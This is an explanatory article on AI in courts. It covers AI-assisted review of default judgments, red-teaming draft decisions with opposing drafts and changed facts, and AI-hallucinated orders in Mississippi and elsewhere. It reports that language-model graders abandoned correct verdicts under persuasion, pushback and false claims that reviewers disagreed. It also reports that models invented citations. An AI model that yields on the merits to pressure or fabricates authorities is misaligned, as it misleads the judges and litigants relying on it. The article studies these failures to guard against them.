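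The reverse happened with the requirement that the company not ask for more than it sued for. Accuracy barely changed, from 90% to 91%, but assisted reviewers missed far fewer defects. By the same arithmetic, unaided reviewers found 11 of the 18 defects and raised about 13 false flags, while assisted reviewers found 17 and raised about 18. That is a considerable improvement for a defendant who isn't there to object to an inflated sum, yet a court looking only at accuracy might conclude that the tool was useless here. A court evaluating such a tool should therefore ask for missed defects and false flags separately.

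Reviewers over-relied on the tool, but only to a limited extent. They caught most of its mistakes, but on most requirements they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided reviewers had got right. Correct recommendations prevented more errors than wrong ones caused. Averaged over the seven requirements, reviewers using the tool were right about 94% of the time, compared with about 93% for the tool alone. On inflated requests, they did slightly worse than the tool alone. A gain of one percentage point is small for a human review that is supposed to be the main safeguard, and the study can't rule out that it was due to chance.

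The researchers also replaced defendants' names in 155 cases with names that people associate with a particular race and gender. The tool's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. They didn't test whether addresses or spending patterns affect its accuracy.

### What doesn't carry over to contested cases

The participants were students new to this work, not judges. Court staff who have reviewed hundreds of these files might spot the tool's mistakes more easily or benefit less from using it. The experiment also lasted only four hours, and reviewers may stop opening the citations after weeks of finding the tool right.

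Students had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's staff have about four. A shorter limit might increase the benefit, because unaided reviewers would run out of time to search the file. It could also eliminate the time saving if both groups used all the time allowed.

The extra time and the checklist may have mattered more than the AI. Students rejected eight of the 11 cases with defects that should have barred judgment without the tool, and nine with it. The court had rejected none of the six such cases in the audit. Some of the gap between the students and the court probably reflects the students' greater willingness to reject, since the unaided group also wrongly rejected 18% of the valid cases on these grounds. But a court could introduce the checklist without buying any software, so a fair test of the tool in practice would compare it with the checklist alone.

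The biggest difference is in the kind of question. A reader can check the file to see whether a complaint gives the date of the last payment, although pairs of annotators still disagreed on this requirement in 12% of cases. The file has no right answer to whether the tenant or the landlord is telling the truth about the walls, and nobody can calculate precision or recall without agreed answers.

GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes on the same checklist. Reviewers wouldn't necessarily be better at catching the mistakes that remain. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should provide better evidence on how reliance develops.

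The same model did much worse when it had to write whole judgments. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 took the written test for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. Neither produced a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions, and the models sometimes cited statutes that don't exist. The texts were so polished that they seemed legally valid to the examiners at first.

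## Testing the reasoning with opposing drafts and changed facts

Checking a draft against its sources won't reveal a weak argument, because a true and correctly cited fact may not support the conclusion drawn from it. To find the weakness, someone has to argue the losing side's case again, this time against the judge's reasons.

Red-teaming a draft decision means deliberately attacking it to find where its reasoning fails. The term comes from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. A judge faces the questions at Braswell's checkpoints while she is still forming her view, but she can red-team a decision only once she has a provisional one. Before language models, few judges could spare a clerk to write a second full judgment that the court would never issue.

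### How to attack a provisional decision

The judge first asks the model for an opposing draft, a judgment in the same case that reaches the other result as persuasively as the record and the law allow. The prompt should state that limit, since a model told to make the landlord win by any means may cite an inspection report he never filed. She should probably withhold her own draft from the model at this stage. Otherwise the opposing draft is likely to answer her points in her order, and it will repeat any mistake she made in framing the issues.

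She then lists the points on which the drafts differ. In the deposit case, they may disagree only about whether the marks were on the walls when the tenant moved in, which she can check against the photographs, and who pays for repainting after six years, which is a question of law. The list should include any fact that only one draft mentions, which is easy to miss because the other draft doesn't contradict it.

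Next she changes one fact, or the reading of one rule, keeps the rest of the case the same, and asks whether the result should change. If she would still find for the tenant had the tenancy lasted six months instead of six years, its length matters less than her reasons suggest. If she changed both the length of the tenancy and the state of the walls, she couldn't tell which affected the result.

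The judge also varies details that should make no difference, such as the tenant's name or the order in which the prompt presents the two sides, and has the model write its analysis again. The researchers in the Los Angeles default judgment study did this with debtors' names. Because a model's answer can change between runs of the same prompt, the judge needs several runs with each name before she can attribute a difference to the name.

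Finally, in her reasons, she answers each objection that is true to the record, legally open and capable of changing the result. One sentence may be enough, such as "The inspection report shows marks, but it dates from four months after the tenant left." If she can't answer an objection, she has found a problem with the draft before signing it.

The closest published routine is in *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), a guide by a Louisiana appeal judge. In this routine, a judge reads the briefs and record without AI, then gets a neutral summary from a tool. The judge next asks the tool for the strongest argument supporting the trial court's ruling, the best counterargument, and a list of the facts that one party emphasises and the other ignores. The judge makes these requests before the court chooses a direction, to check whether the tool has understood the case. A judge could repeat them afterwards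 to test the decision. Schlegel presents the guide as one judge's evolving approach and reports no results.

Lawyers have started to build tools for the same purpose. Legal Futures' *Solicitor builds AI adversary designed to dismantle legal arguments* describes a personal project by Larissa Meredith-Flister, software that questions a lawyer about gaps and inconsistencies in a witness statement or draft submission. A lawyer who finds a weak argument this way can drop it before the hearing, whereas a judge who finds that her main ground is weak may have to change the result.

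### A debt claim that depends on a date

Suppose a creditor must sue within four years of the debtor's last payment, and files its claim on 20 April 2024. The creditor's ledger dates the last payment to 4 March 2020, which would make the claim 47 days late. But one of the creditor's employees swore in a declaration that the payment was made on 9 June 2020, which would put the filing 50 days before the deadline. The judge provisionally prefers the ledger, because its entries date from the time of the payments, and decides to dismiss the claim.

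A fair opposing draft could argue that the employee swore to the June date under penalty of perjury and that ledgers sometimes omit payments. It could not attribute the gap to a change of accounting software unless the record contained evidence of that change. Without such evidence, the judge would have to strike out the explanation even if it was plausible.

The result must stay the same when the judge changes the debtor's name, but it reverses, as it should, when she changes the date of the last payment from 4 March to 9 June. By trying dates in between, she finds that it reverses around 20 April 2020, four years before filing. She therefore doesn't need to know exactly when the debtor last paid, only whether he paid anything after that day, and his bank statements for the following seven weeks might show whether he did.

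A changed version of the case adds a text message of 1 May 2021, in which the debtor admits that he owes the money, and a rule that a "written acknowledgement" restarts the four years. If the message counts as a written acknowledgement, the creditor had until 1 May 2025.

| Date of last payment | Text message doesn't count | Text message counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2020 (ledger) | 47 days late | In time |
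| 9 June 2020 (declaration) | In time | In time |

The creditor is in time in three of the table's four cells, but that doesn't mean it has a 75% chance of winning. The judge can dismiss the claim as late only if she accepts the ledger date and also holds that the message doesn't count. Her provisional decision dealt only with the date, so it is now incomplete. If she finds instead that the debtor paid in June, she doesn't have to decide what "written acknowledgement" means in this case.

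A model could draft a judgment adopting either reading. The broad reading would accept a text message because it consists of written words and the rule exists to secure reliable proof that the debtor accepts the debt. The narrow reading would require something more deliberate than a message typed on a phone, because restarting a four-year limit is a serious step. The judge can test each reading by changing the document. If a text message counts because it is in writing, a voice message transcribed by the phone may count too. If a text message fails because nobody signed it, an unsigned letter also fails. These variations show what each reading would commit her to, but she still has to choose between them and explain her choice.

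### Dissents, hypotheticals and considering the opposite

In appeal courts, a dissent already serves as a form of opposing draft. In 1996 Antonin Scalia gave Ruth Bader Ginsburg an early copy of his dissent in a case about the all-male Virginia Military Institute, and she later said that answering it had improved her majority opinion. A trial judge sitting alone has no colleague to write a dissent. An AI draft can partly fill that gap, but a dissent is also evidence that a competent judge who heard the case disagrees. A model will write for whichever side the prompt names, so its opposing draft is not evidence that the case is close.

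Dissenting judges also test a ruling by asking what else it would affect. In a 2010 dissent about removing federal officials from office, Justice Stephen Breyer attached a 43-page survey of offices that the majority's reasoning might affect. Ho and Martin report that a Stanford system for searching statutes repeated the survey in under an hour. It found 93% of the officials Breyer had listed and at least eight more who plausibly met his criteria. One of the additional officials was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from removal the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later. A judge choosing between two readings of "written acknowledgement" could use a similar search to find the other statutes that use the phrase.

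At oral argument, judges put hypotheticals to counsel, who may have to concede that their rule would produce absurd results. Ho and Martin had a model generate questions for a US appeal about TikTok, and conference attendees were divided over which of two questions a human had asked. But the model's questions followed the emphasis of the briefs, so an issue that took up half of the briefing also took up about half of the questions, whereas judges often ask about what the parties avoided. A judge who wants hypotheticals on neglected points should ask for them explicitly. She should also check the premises of her own questions, because when Ho and Martin asked one that contained a fabricated holding, the model reasoned from it as if it were real.

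Psychologists recommend the strategy "consider the opposite" to reduce bias. In a 1984 study, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave mixed research on capital punishment to people with firm views on it. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias. Asking them whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result helped more. The judge in the debt case can ask herself whether she would find the ledger as reliable if it had given the June date. The researchers also reduced bias with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, which is closer to reading an opposing draft.

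Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that the remedy also weakens anchoring. They suggested a high or a low price for a used car to German car experts, then asked them to value it. The suggestion had less influence on experts who first gave reasons why it might be wrong. Neither paper tested judges writing judgments. The car experts also came up with the counterarguments themselves, and reading a fluent list from a model may take less thought and help less. A judge could write down her own best argument for the losing side before she opens the opposing draft.

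### How well models argue the losing side

*CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI research tools can argue either side of a case. The researchers took 50 US court decisions and gave the tools the facts, a legal question and a side to support. Lawyers and paralegals then marked the analyses from 0 to 4 on how relevant the citations were, whether the tool had identified all the conditions of each rule, and whether the conclusions followed. More than 60% of the outputs contained invalid arguments and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations.

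The fullest results are for OpenAI's GPT-4o with its Deep Research feature:

| Task | Citations | Conditions of rules | Validity of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the side that won | 3.33 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Same, with the most important fact removed | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Same, with the least important fact removed | 3.13 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Argue for the side that lost | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.25 |

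The averages don't show how much the losing-side analyses varied in quality. Two-thirds scored 3 for validity, the same proportion as for the winning side. The average was lower because a quarter of the losing-side analyses scored only 0 or 1 and none got full marks, while no winning-side analysis scored below 2. A judge who receives a weak opposing draft therefore shouldn't conclude that the losing party has no case, since the draft may just be one of the failures. Some drafts may even switch sides, as a change of stance accounts for 8% of the errors the researchers counted.

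The gap between the two sides probably overstates how much the models struggled to argue for the losing side. Courts presumably reject the weaker argument more often than not, so anyone would find the losing side harder to argue well. The tools could also find the original decisions, with their arguments for the winner, on the web.

In some tests, Han and colleagues removed a fact from the case and had the tool reach the court's result without it. They reasoned that losing an important fact should force a new argument, while losing a trivial one should leave the analysis largely intact. They conclude that removing key facts makes the tools brittle, but for GPT-4o, removing the least important fact lowered validity almost as much as removing the most important one. Each result is based on only about 15 cases, and the prompts for these tests also included an instruction not to reuse the court's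 method, which could explain much of the drop. A judge who tries the same test should remove a trivial fact first, to see how much the draft changes when nothing important is missing.

Having a second model choose the better draft would save time but looks unwise. Han and colleagues compared models' marks for validity with the lawyers' marks. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7, the correlation was 0.81 on losing-side analyses but zero on winning-side ones. For OpenAI's o3, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.20. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports that a model's marks for the written decisions from the Polish appeal board exam differed substantially from the human assessments. These models are now old, and newer ones probably argue and mark better, but a court should still compare a current model's marks with its own judges' marks before relying on the model.

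### Details that shouldn't change the result

Public anger about an employer is not a lawful reason to increase a worker's compensation. In the AAAI-26 conference paper *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues tested whether such anger influences models. They took 10,000 Chinese labour judgments from 2019 to 2021, removed the courts' reasoning and results, and had five models set the compensation. They then had the models set it again with added figures from the video platform Douyin, such as the number of comments on a labour topic and the share that were negative.

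The table gives each model's average award as a multiple of the real court's, calculated from the deviations in the paper.

| Model | Without public opinion | With public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 1.85 | 3.87 |
| ChatGLM-4-9b | 2.26 | 2.46 |
| gemma-2-9b | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.52 | 1.78 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1.40 | 1.48 |

All five averages rose, but they were already well above the courts' awards before anyone mentioned public opinion. An average of ratios is also sensitive to cases in which the court awarded very little. Mentioning public opinion made farui-plus less stable, though not always less accurate. For workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners, its awards rose from 1.37 times the real award to 16.68 times. For service and sales workers, they fell from 5.16 times to 1.66 times.

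The experiment also appears to have changed two things at once. The first prompt told the model to act as a judge applying labour law strictly, and the second replaced that instruction with public-opinion figures, so some of the increase may come from the missing instruction. A cleaner test would have kept the instruction and added only the figures. Judges are unlikely to paste comment counts into a prompt, but Xie and colleagues point out that one who has followed a public controversy might describe the case in loaded terms without noticing.

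Smaller irrelevant details can affect a model's answer too. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* describes a study in which Carissa Chen asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts. A remark that red is the best colour in the world influenced the answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable.

Human judges can fail such tests. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that had already been used in an experiment on 31 US federal judges. The researchers separately varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges had done the reverse. A judge can therefore test her own reasoning in the same way, for example by asking whether she would read "written acknowledgement" as broadly if the creditor were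 a hospital instead of a debt buyer.

### When a model changes its mind

When a judge argues with a chatbot about her decision, it may soon agree with her or abandon a position she thought was sound. *Jagged Judges*, an August 2026 preprint by researchers at Meta, measured this tendency with a set of tests called the Wiggle Framework. The "judges" in the title are language models that grade text automatically, for instance by deciding whether a chatbot's answer is unsafe or whether a machine wrote a passage. The study involved no courts or legal disputes.

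Researchers asked nine models for verdicts in 14 grading tasks, then challenged them for up to ten turns. The models reversed 25–71% of their verdicts in response to simple scripted challenges, such as an expression of doubt, a counterargument or a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. They reversed 62–91% when another model adapted its arguments to the conversation. Repeating a question, adding random characters or reordering the arguments changed only 2–9% of verdicts. A model that gives the same answer every time may still change it when challenged. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent of the nine under repetition but the fourth most easily moved under sustained challenge.

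The 25–71% range seems to describe results for invented reviewers, the most effective scripted tactic, in yes-or-no tasks. Averages for the milder challenges ranged from 2% to 47%. The researchers had also selected borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts reversed under scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower. They didn't test people under the same conditions, so the study can't show whether human graders would have reversed fewer verdicts.

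Between 56% and 63% of the reversals under scripted pressure moved away from the correct answer, as did 70% of those with the adaptive persuader. A reversal can still be informative, depending on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gets 80 of 100 verdicts right, and pushback reverses 15 of those and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Then 60% of the reversals make things worse, and accepting them all would reduce the number of correct verdicts from 80 to 75. But the original verdict was wrong in 40% of the reversed cases, compared with 20% overall, so a reversal can be a reason to look again without being a reason to change the decision.

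*Jagged Judges* found that verdicts were least stable on items where the nine models had disagreed before anyone challenged them. Such disagreement predicted reversals more strongly than a single model's inconsistency did (average correlations of 0.59 and 0.42 in absolute value). A judge might therefore learn more by putting the limitation question to several models separately than by arguing with one of them for ten turns. Disagreement would suggest that the question is hard, though it wouldn't show that her answer is wrong.

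The wording of a challenge also matters. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested automated evaluators that could run code and query databases to check another AI agent's work. A single false note saying that an expert had already found the work incomplete overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one example, an evaluator confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully but still failed the agent. Stating that an error was present influenced the evaluators far more than asking them to check for one. For a judge, "check whether the file shows any payment after 20 April 2020" is therefore a better prompt than "the claim is out of time, isn't it?"

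Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a fair hearing requires a decision-maker who can be persuaded, but that one who follows the better advocate regardless of the merits is a bad judge. They designed a test using 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which the real judges had disagreed. Models of varying skill argue the two sides while the facts and law stay the same, and the researchers measure how much the result depends on who argues each side.

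The same danger exists when a human judge compares two drafts. If she wrote the first one herself when tired and a model polished the opposing one, the opposing draft may seem stronger than it is. Reducing both drafts to numbered points, each with its evidence, would remove much of the advantage that polish gives.

### Shared blind spots and points nobody argued

Two drafts can disagree on every contested issue and still make the same mistake. If both rely on the creditor's filing date, and the court's register gives a different one, comparing the drafts won't reveal the error. Using a different model for the opposing draft may help a little, but both models will still work from the same file and question.

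In *The Tool Followed My Instructions*, Schlegel describes a case before his court that had become moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to resolve. The AI tool didn't raise this because nobody had asked about it, but his law clerk noticed without being asked. An opposing draft on the same question would probably have missed it too. A judge can add mootness, jurisdiction and time limits to a standing list of checks, as Schlegel says he can in the prompt for his next case, but the list will only cover problems that someone has thought of before.

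An opposing draft can also contain a good argument that neither party made. Suppose the debtor's text message is among the exhibits, but the creditor never argued that it restarted the time limit. If the judge relies on that argument without warning, the debtor loses on a point he had no chance to answer. He might have said that the message concerned another debt, or that his brother sent it. Suttle and Lillis quote a standard account of fair procedure under which a decision must rest only on material that the parties could see and answer. The judge should normally tell both sides about the point and invite submissions, or leave it out.

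Inviting submissions doesn't always solve the problem, because a court that keeps supplying arguments may stop looking neutral. In 2020 the US Supreme Court set aside a Ninth Circuit decision because the appeal judges had reshaped the case around their own questions, even though they had allowed further argument on them. Judges elsewhere have more freedom to raise points, particularly when a litigant has no lawyer. A model can generate 20 new arguments in a minute, so any court that uses opposing drafts needs a rule about which arguments the judge may pursue.

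No court appears to have published an evaluation of opposing drafts or of red-teaming judgments. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) asks which objections to AI-assisted judgments are real limits and which could be addressed by human oversight and better institutions. Red-teaming is a plausible form of such oversight, but its value is still unproven.

A trial would have to allow for the extra time the method takes. If judges with an opposing draft spend 30 more minutes on each case, the comparison group should get 30 more minutes with the file, since rereading the evidence might expose just as many mistakes. The researchers should also count the sound decisions that judges abandon after reading a persuasive but false draft. If there were many, the method could do more harm than good even if it corrected some errors.

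## Signing, disclosing and answering for the text

When a judge signs an AI draft, it becomes the court's judgment and she is responsible for everything in it. The losing party can appeal, but in the United States he generally can't sue her for damages, and nobody can call the model as a witness. Appeal courts have reviewed few judgments that AI helped to write. They have much more experience with judges who signed drafts written by the winning side's lawyer, and three rulings on that practice suggest how they might treat AI drafts.

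### Judgments copied from a lawyer

In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that findings a judge adopts word for word from the winner's draft are still the court's own, so an appeal court can overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. Phyllis Anderson had applied to run a North Carolina city's recreation programme, and the city hired a man. The trial judge told the lawyers in a short memorandum that she had won her discrimination claim, and why, and asked her lawyer to draft full findings. The city objected to the draft at length, and the judge's final version differed considerably from it. A federal appeal court still examined the findings with special suspicion and reversed the decision. The Supreme Court restored it, though it criticised judges who adopt a winner's findings word for word.

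By that rule, proving that a model wrote the findings wouldn't be enough to win an appeal. But it helped in *Anderson* that the judge had set out a framework in advance and let the city respond to the draft. A judge who gives a model her result and her grounds also provides a framework, but the losing side normally gets no chance to object to the model's text before she signs it.

The copying in *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013) was much heavier. IG, a trading firm, sued two customers over their losses, and the English trial judge took about 94% of the words in his judgment from the closing submissions of IG's lawyer. The Court of Appeal called this "thoroughly bad practice" but dismissed the customers' appeal, because the judge's few additions and changes showed that he had considered their arguments. The equivalent test for an AI draft is whether the signed judgment shows that the judge engaged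 with the losing side's case. Sir Stephen Sedley, one of the appeal judges, said that technology had made such copying both "seductively easy" and easy to prove.

In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a family sued over brain damage their son suffered at birth. Of the 368 paragraphs in the trial judge's reasons, 321 came almost word for word from the family's submissions. An appeal court ordered a new trial because of the copying, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that the copying did not justify one. Canadian courts presume that judges decide cases themselves unless a party presents convincing evidence that they did not. The test is whether a reasonable person would conclude from the copying that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently. This judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which counted in his favour. The Supreme Court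 upheld his finding of liability against one doctor but overturned the others because they were wrong.

An AI draft would probably pass all three tests if the judge had read the file, decided the case herself and checked the text, but it might also pass if she had only skimmed it. In *Crinion* and *Cojocaru*, the lawyers' submissions were in the court file, so anyone could compare them with the judgment and see what the judge had added. With an AI draft, the parties have nothing to compare the judgment with. A model that drafts a judgment in the tenant's favour will also include a paragraph on why the landlord's best argument fails, and that paragraph would look like evidence that the judge had considered the argument.

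### The restraining order in Mississippi

The best-known failure began with a 2025 Mississippi law, H.B. 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and activist groups sued, arguing that the law violated their right to free speech. On 20 July 2025 Judge Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that stopped the state from enforcing parts of the law.

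PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes the appeal court's later count of the order's errors. The court found that the order included 11 plaintiffs and two defendants who weren't in the complaint, and declarations from four people who did not exist or had taken no part in the case. The order also contained false quotations from the law and claimed that the law had already ended apparently fictitious DEI programmes at three colleges.

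Lawyers on both sides noticed the errors, according to the Magnolia Tribune. On 22 July the state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs and asked the judge to correct the order. He issued a replacement the next day, backdated it to 20 July and took the original off the public docket. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* adds that he declined to explain the errors and dismissed them as "clerical".

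Wingate heard three witnesses on 5 and 6 August and then granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a case is pending. His order, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025), described the July order as revised and corrected, and relied on it in finding that the plaintiffs had standing to sue.

Wingate (2025) explained the errors only in October, after Senator Grassley asked about them. In a letter to the federal courts' Administrative Office, he wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to compile public information from the docket, and that an early draft had been filed without going through the several levels of review usual in his chambers. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not a mistake in the core legal reasoning. He didn't say whether he had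 read the draft before it was filed.

A skipped review could explain the order of 20 July, but not its replacement, which still cited a nonexistent appeal decision, "Cousins v. School Bd. of City of Norfolk". According to the passages of the appeal court's opinion quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the false citation came to light only when the appeal judges heard argument, more than 13 months after the supposed correction. Either nobody had looked up the replacement's citations, or someone had and missed the error.

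Before the hearing on 31 August 2026, the judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit told the lawyers to be ready to discuss moving the case to another judge, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. At the hearing, one of them asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). On 22 October, the court vacated the injunction and ordered that a different judge take over the case.

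The plaintiffs then had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, according to the Associated Press report *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban*, published in the Los Angeles Times. The law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused a petition. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a 4 December summary by the law firm Dechert, mentions no petition but is too brief to rule one out.

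### Invented facts and bad law

In *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*, Stieber (2026) reports that the appeal court attributed the invented parties, declarations, quotations and *Cousins* case to AI. The court also found serious legal errors that a judge could have made without AI.

The appeal court's main criticism concerned *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about challenges to a whole law on free speech grounds. The challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, so a judge must work out everything the law covers before comparing the two. Wingate treated this as a formality that the plaintiffs had satisfied by naming programmes and books they thought were "arguably on the chopping block". The appeal court also complained that he cited only two cases in concluding that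 the law violated the First Amendment.

Legal 500's *Legal Analysis So Poor That It Hardly Deserves the Label* (2026) is a polemic against all use of AI by lawyers, but it quotes the opinion at length. In those passages, the court criticised Wingate for accepting the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments, and for ignoring that several of the challenged provisions arguably only prohibit unlawful discrimination.

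It is unclear whether AI had any part in these errors. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, said that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, but that reads more like a jibe than a finding. Wingate has acknowledged that AI was used in the July order but has not acknowledged its use in the injunction. The result was unanimous, but the detailed criticism comes from two of the three judges. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph of the opinion and asked for a fuller look at the law when the case returned to the district court.

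The legal errors alone would probably have been enough to overturn the injunction, much as the Canadian judge's findings were overturned on their merits after the complaint about copying had failed. The hallucinations mattered more to the question of which judge should hear the case next. The Fifth Circuit asked whether Wingate could put aside views based on findings it now knew to be false, whether sending the case back to him would damage public respect for the courts, and whether the gain in fairness from reassigning it would justify the repeated work. It thought he would be tempted to prove that his first view had been right.

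It also held his correction against him because he had deleted the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. A judge who finds a hallucination in a signed judgment should therefore delete it and explain whether the result still stands. For example, if a tenant won partly on the evidence of a witness who never testified, the judge should say whether the remaining evidence supports the order. If it doesn't, she has to change the order.

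### Errors in New Jersey, Oklahoma and Georgia

On the day Wingate replaced his order, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a ruling in a securities case involving a biopharmaceutical company. Defence lawyers had pointed out false quotations attributed to the defendants and to earlier decisions. Neals had also written that courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reports his explanation that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research.

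According to Dechert, an Oklahoma judge told a state investigator that he had done research with ChatGPT himself and that an order he drafted cited two cases that don't exist. In his account, no clerk or intern was involved, so a rule about what staff may do would not have helped.

Two Georgia cases follow the pattern of *Anderson*, but with worse drafting. Three former employees of Henry County Schools sued for race discrimination, and the trial judge signed an order written by their lawyer that relied on at least one hallucinated case. In June 2026 the state's Court of Appeals reversed parts of the decision and told the trial court to reconsider the federal discrimination claims. The appeal judges found it "troubling" that the lawyer submitted such an order and "regrettable" that the court didn't notice, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal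 citations*.

In the other case, a judge denied a man named Payne a new trial after his murder conviction, in an order apparently copied from the prosecutor's draft. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Nels Peterson, who counted at least five nonexistent cases and at least five more that did not support the points they were cited for. The prosecutor replied that the trial court had revised her draft. Peterson answered that the nonexistent cases were already in her first brief, so the trial court had two chances to find them.

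The steps for checking a draft against the file and the law would have caught all of these errors, mostly within minutes.

| Order | Errors | Check that would have caught them | Where they came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingate, original | Invented parties, declarations and quotations from the law | Compare the parties with the current complaint, the declarations with the docket and the quotations with the statute | Lawyers on both sides |
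| Wingate, replacement | One nonexistent case | Look up every citation | Appeal hearing |
| Neals | False quotations and reversed outcomes | Search the sources for the exact words and read how each case ended | Defence lawyers |
| Oklahoma | Two nonexistent cases | Look up every citation | Not reported |
| Henry County | At least one nonexistent case | Look up every citation before signing | Appeal |
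| Payne | Nonexistent cases, unsupported points and invented quotations | Look up and read every authority | Appeal hearing |

The Mississippi plaintiffs amended their complaint twice in the summer of 2025 and changed the parties each time, so a clerk who compared the order with the first complaint could have flagged real parties as fake.

The last column doesn't show how often chambers catch their own errors, because the public doesn't hear about a fake case that a clerk finds before signature. These episodes therefore show how drafts fail but can't be used to estimate how often. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has documented more than 1,600 AI hallucination incidents in courts and arbitrations worldwide, according to CBS News, but his count also includes only those that somebody noticed.

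### Whether the new safeguards would work

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he receives it. How much this helps depends on whether the second clerk checks every citation from scratch. Suppose each clerk, working alone, would catch 80% of the false citations. If both check properly, 4% get through (0.2 × 0.2). If the second skims because a colleague has already checked, and catches only a fifth of what the first missed, 16% get through. The second clerk should therefore check the sources without seeing the first clerk's marks.

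Wingate's staff also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. This is an easy and strong safeguard against invented authorities, since nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. It would have exposed *Cousins*, which was still in the replacement order when Wingate described the new procedure to the Administrative Office, so evidently nobody had applied it to that order. To catch the 13 invented parties, the four absent declarants and the false quotations from the statute, staff would also have to attach the current complaint, the declarations and the text of the law. Someone also has to read the printed cases to catch any that the draft misdescribes.

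Neither measure addresses the cause Wingate gave, that someone filed the wrong version. The clerk's office could address it by refusing to file any order until the judge had personally released that exact file. This would take the judge a few seconds and would make it hard to say afterwards that someone had filed a draft by mistake.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes Neals's written policy, which forbids law clerks and interns to use AI when drafting opinions or orders, and his several levels of review. Neals wrote in his letter that he had already banned such use orally and that the intern had broken the rule without telling anyone. A written rule is harder to misunderstand, but it won't stop an intern from secretly using a chatbot on a phone. It is also unclear what the ban covers, because publishers now build AI into ordinary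 research products. Wingate noted that even the citation checker his chambers uses contains AI. The review levels probably protect Neals more than the ban does, since they work whether or not anyone admits to using a chatbot.

Courts could also let the lawyers check a judgment for errors before it is published. English judges often send them a draft in confidence shortly beforehand, so that they can point out typing errors and other obvious mistakes. Lawyers may not use this to reargue the case, but they could point out a mistake as obvious as an invented plaintiff. The lawyers in Mississippi spotted the problems in two days. Circulating a draft would also restore some of what the city had in *Anderson*, a chance to see the text before the court adopted it. It would not help a defendant who never responded, and there may not be time for it when an order is urgent.

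A judge without a law clerk can look up each citation herself just before signing. She can also refuse to sign a party's draft order until that party's lawyer has attached every cited authority and the other side has had time to object.

### What to tell the parties

The US federal courts leave disclosure to the judgment of the people who use AI. Their interim guidance recommends that users consider whether to disclose it, to whom, and whether doing so fits with confidentiality and other duties, according to what the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Senator Grassley.

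A court can choose not to disclose that AI drafted a judgment. Judges don't announce which paragraphs a clerk drafted, and English guidance accepts that they generally needn't describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. A reader can assess the reasons without knowing how they were drafted, and a label might make people distrust a sound judgment or encourage the loser to appeal because AI was used. After *Anderson*, an appeal on that ground alone should fail, but the winner would still spend time and money opposing it. Silence becomes a problem when the parties find out for themselves. Wingate gave no proper explanation for three months, and by then people were arguing about concealment as well as accuracy. Parties who are unaware of an AI draft also won't know to check for the errors AI tends to make.

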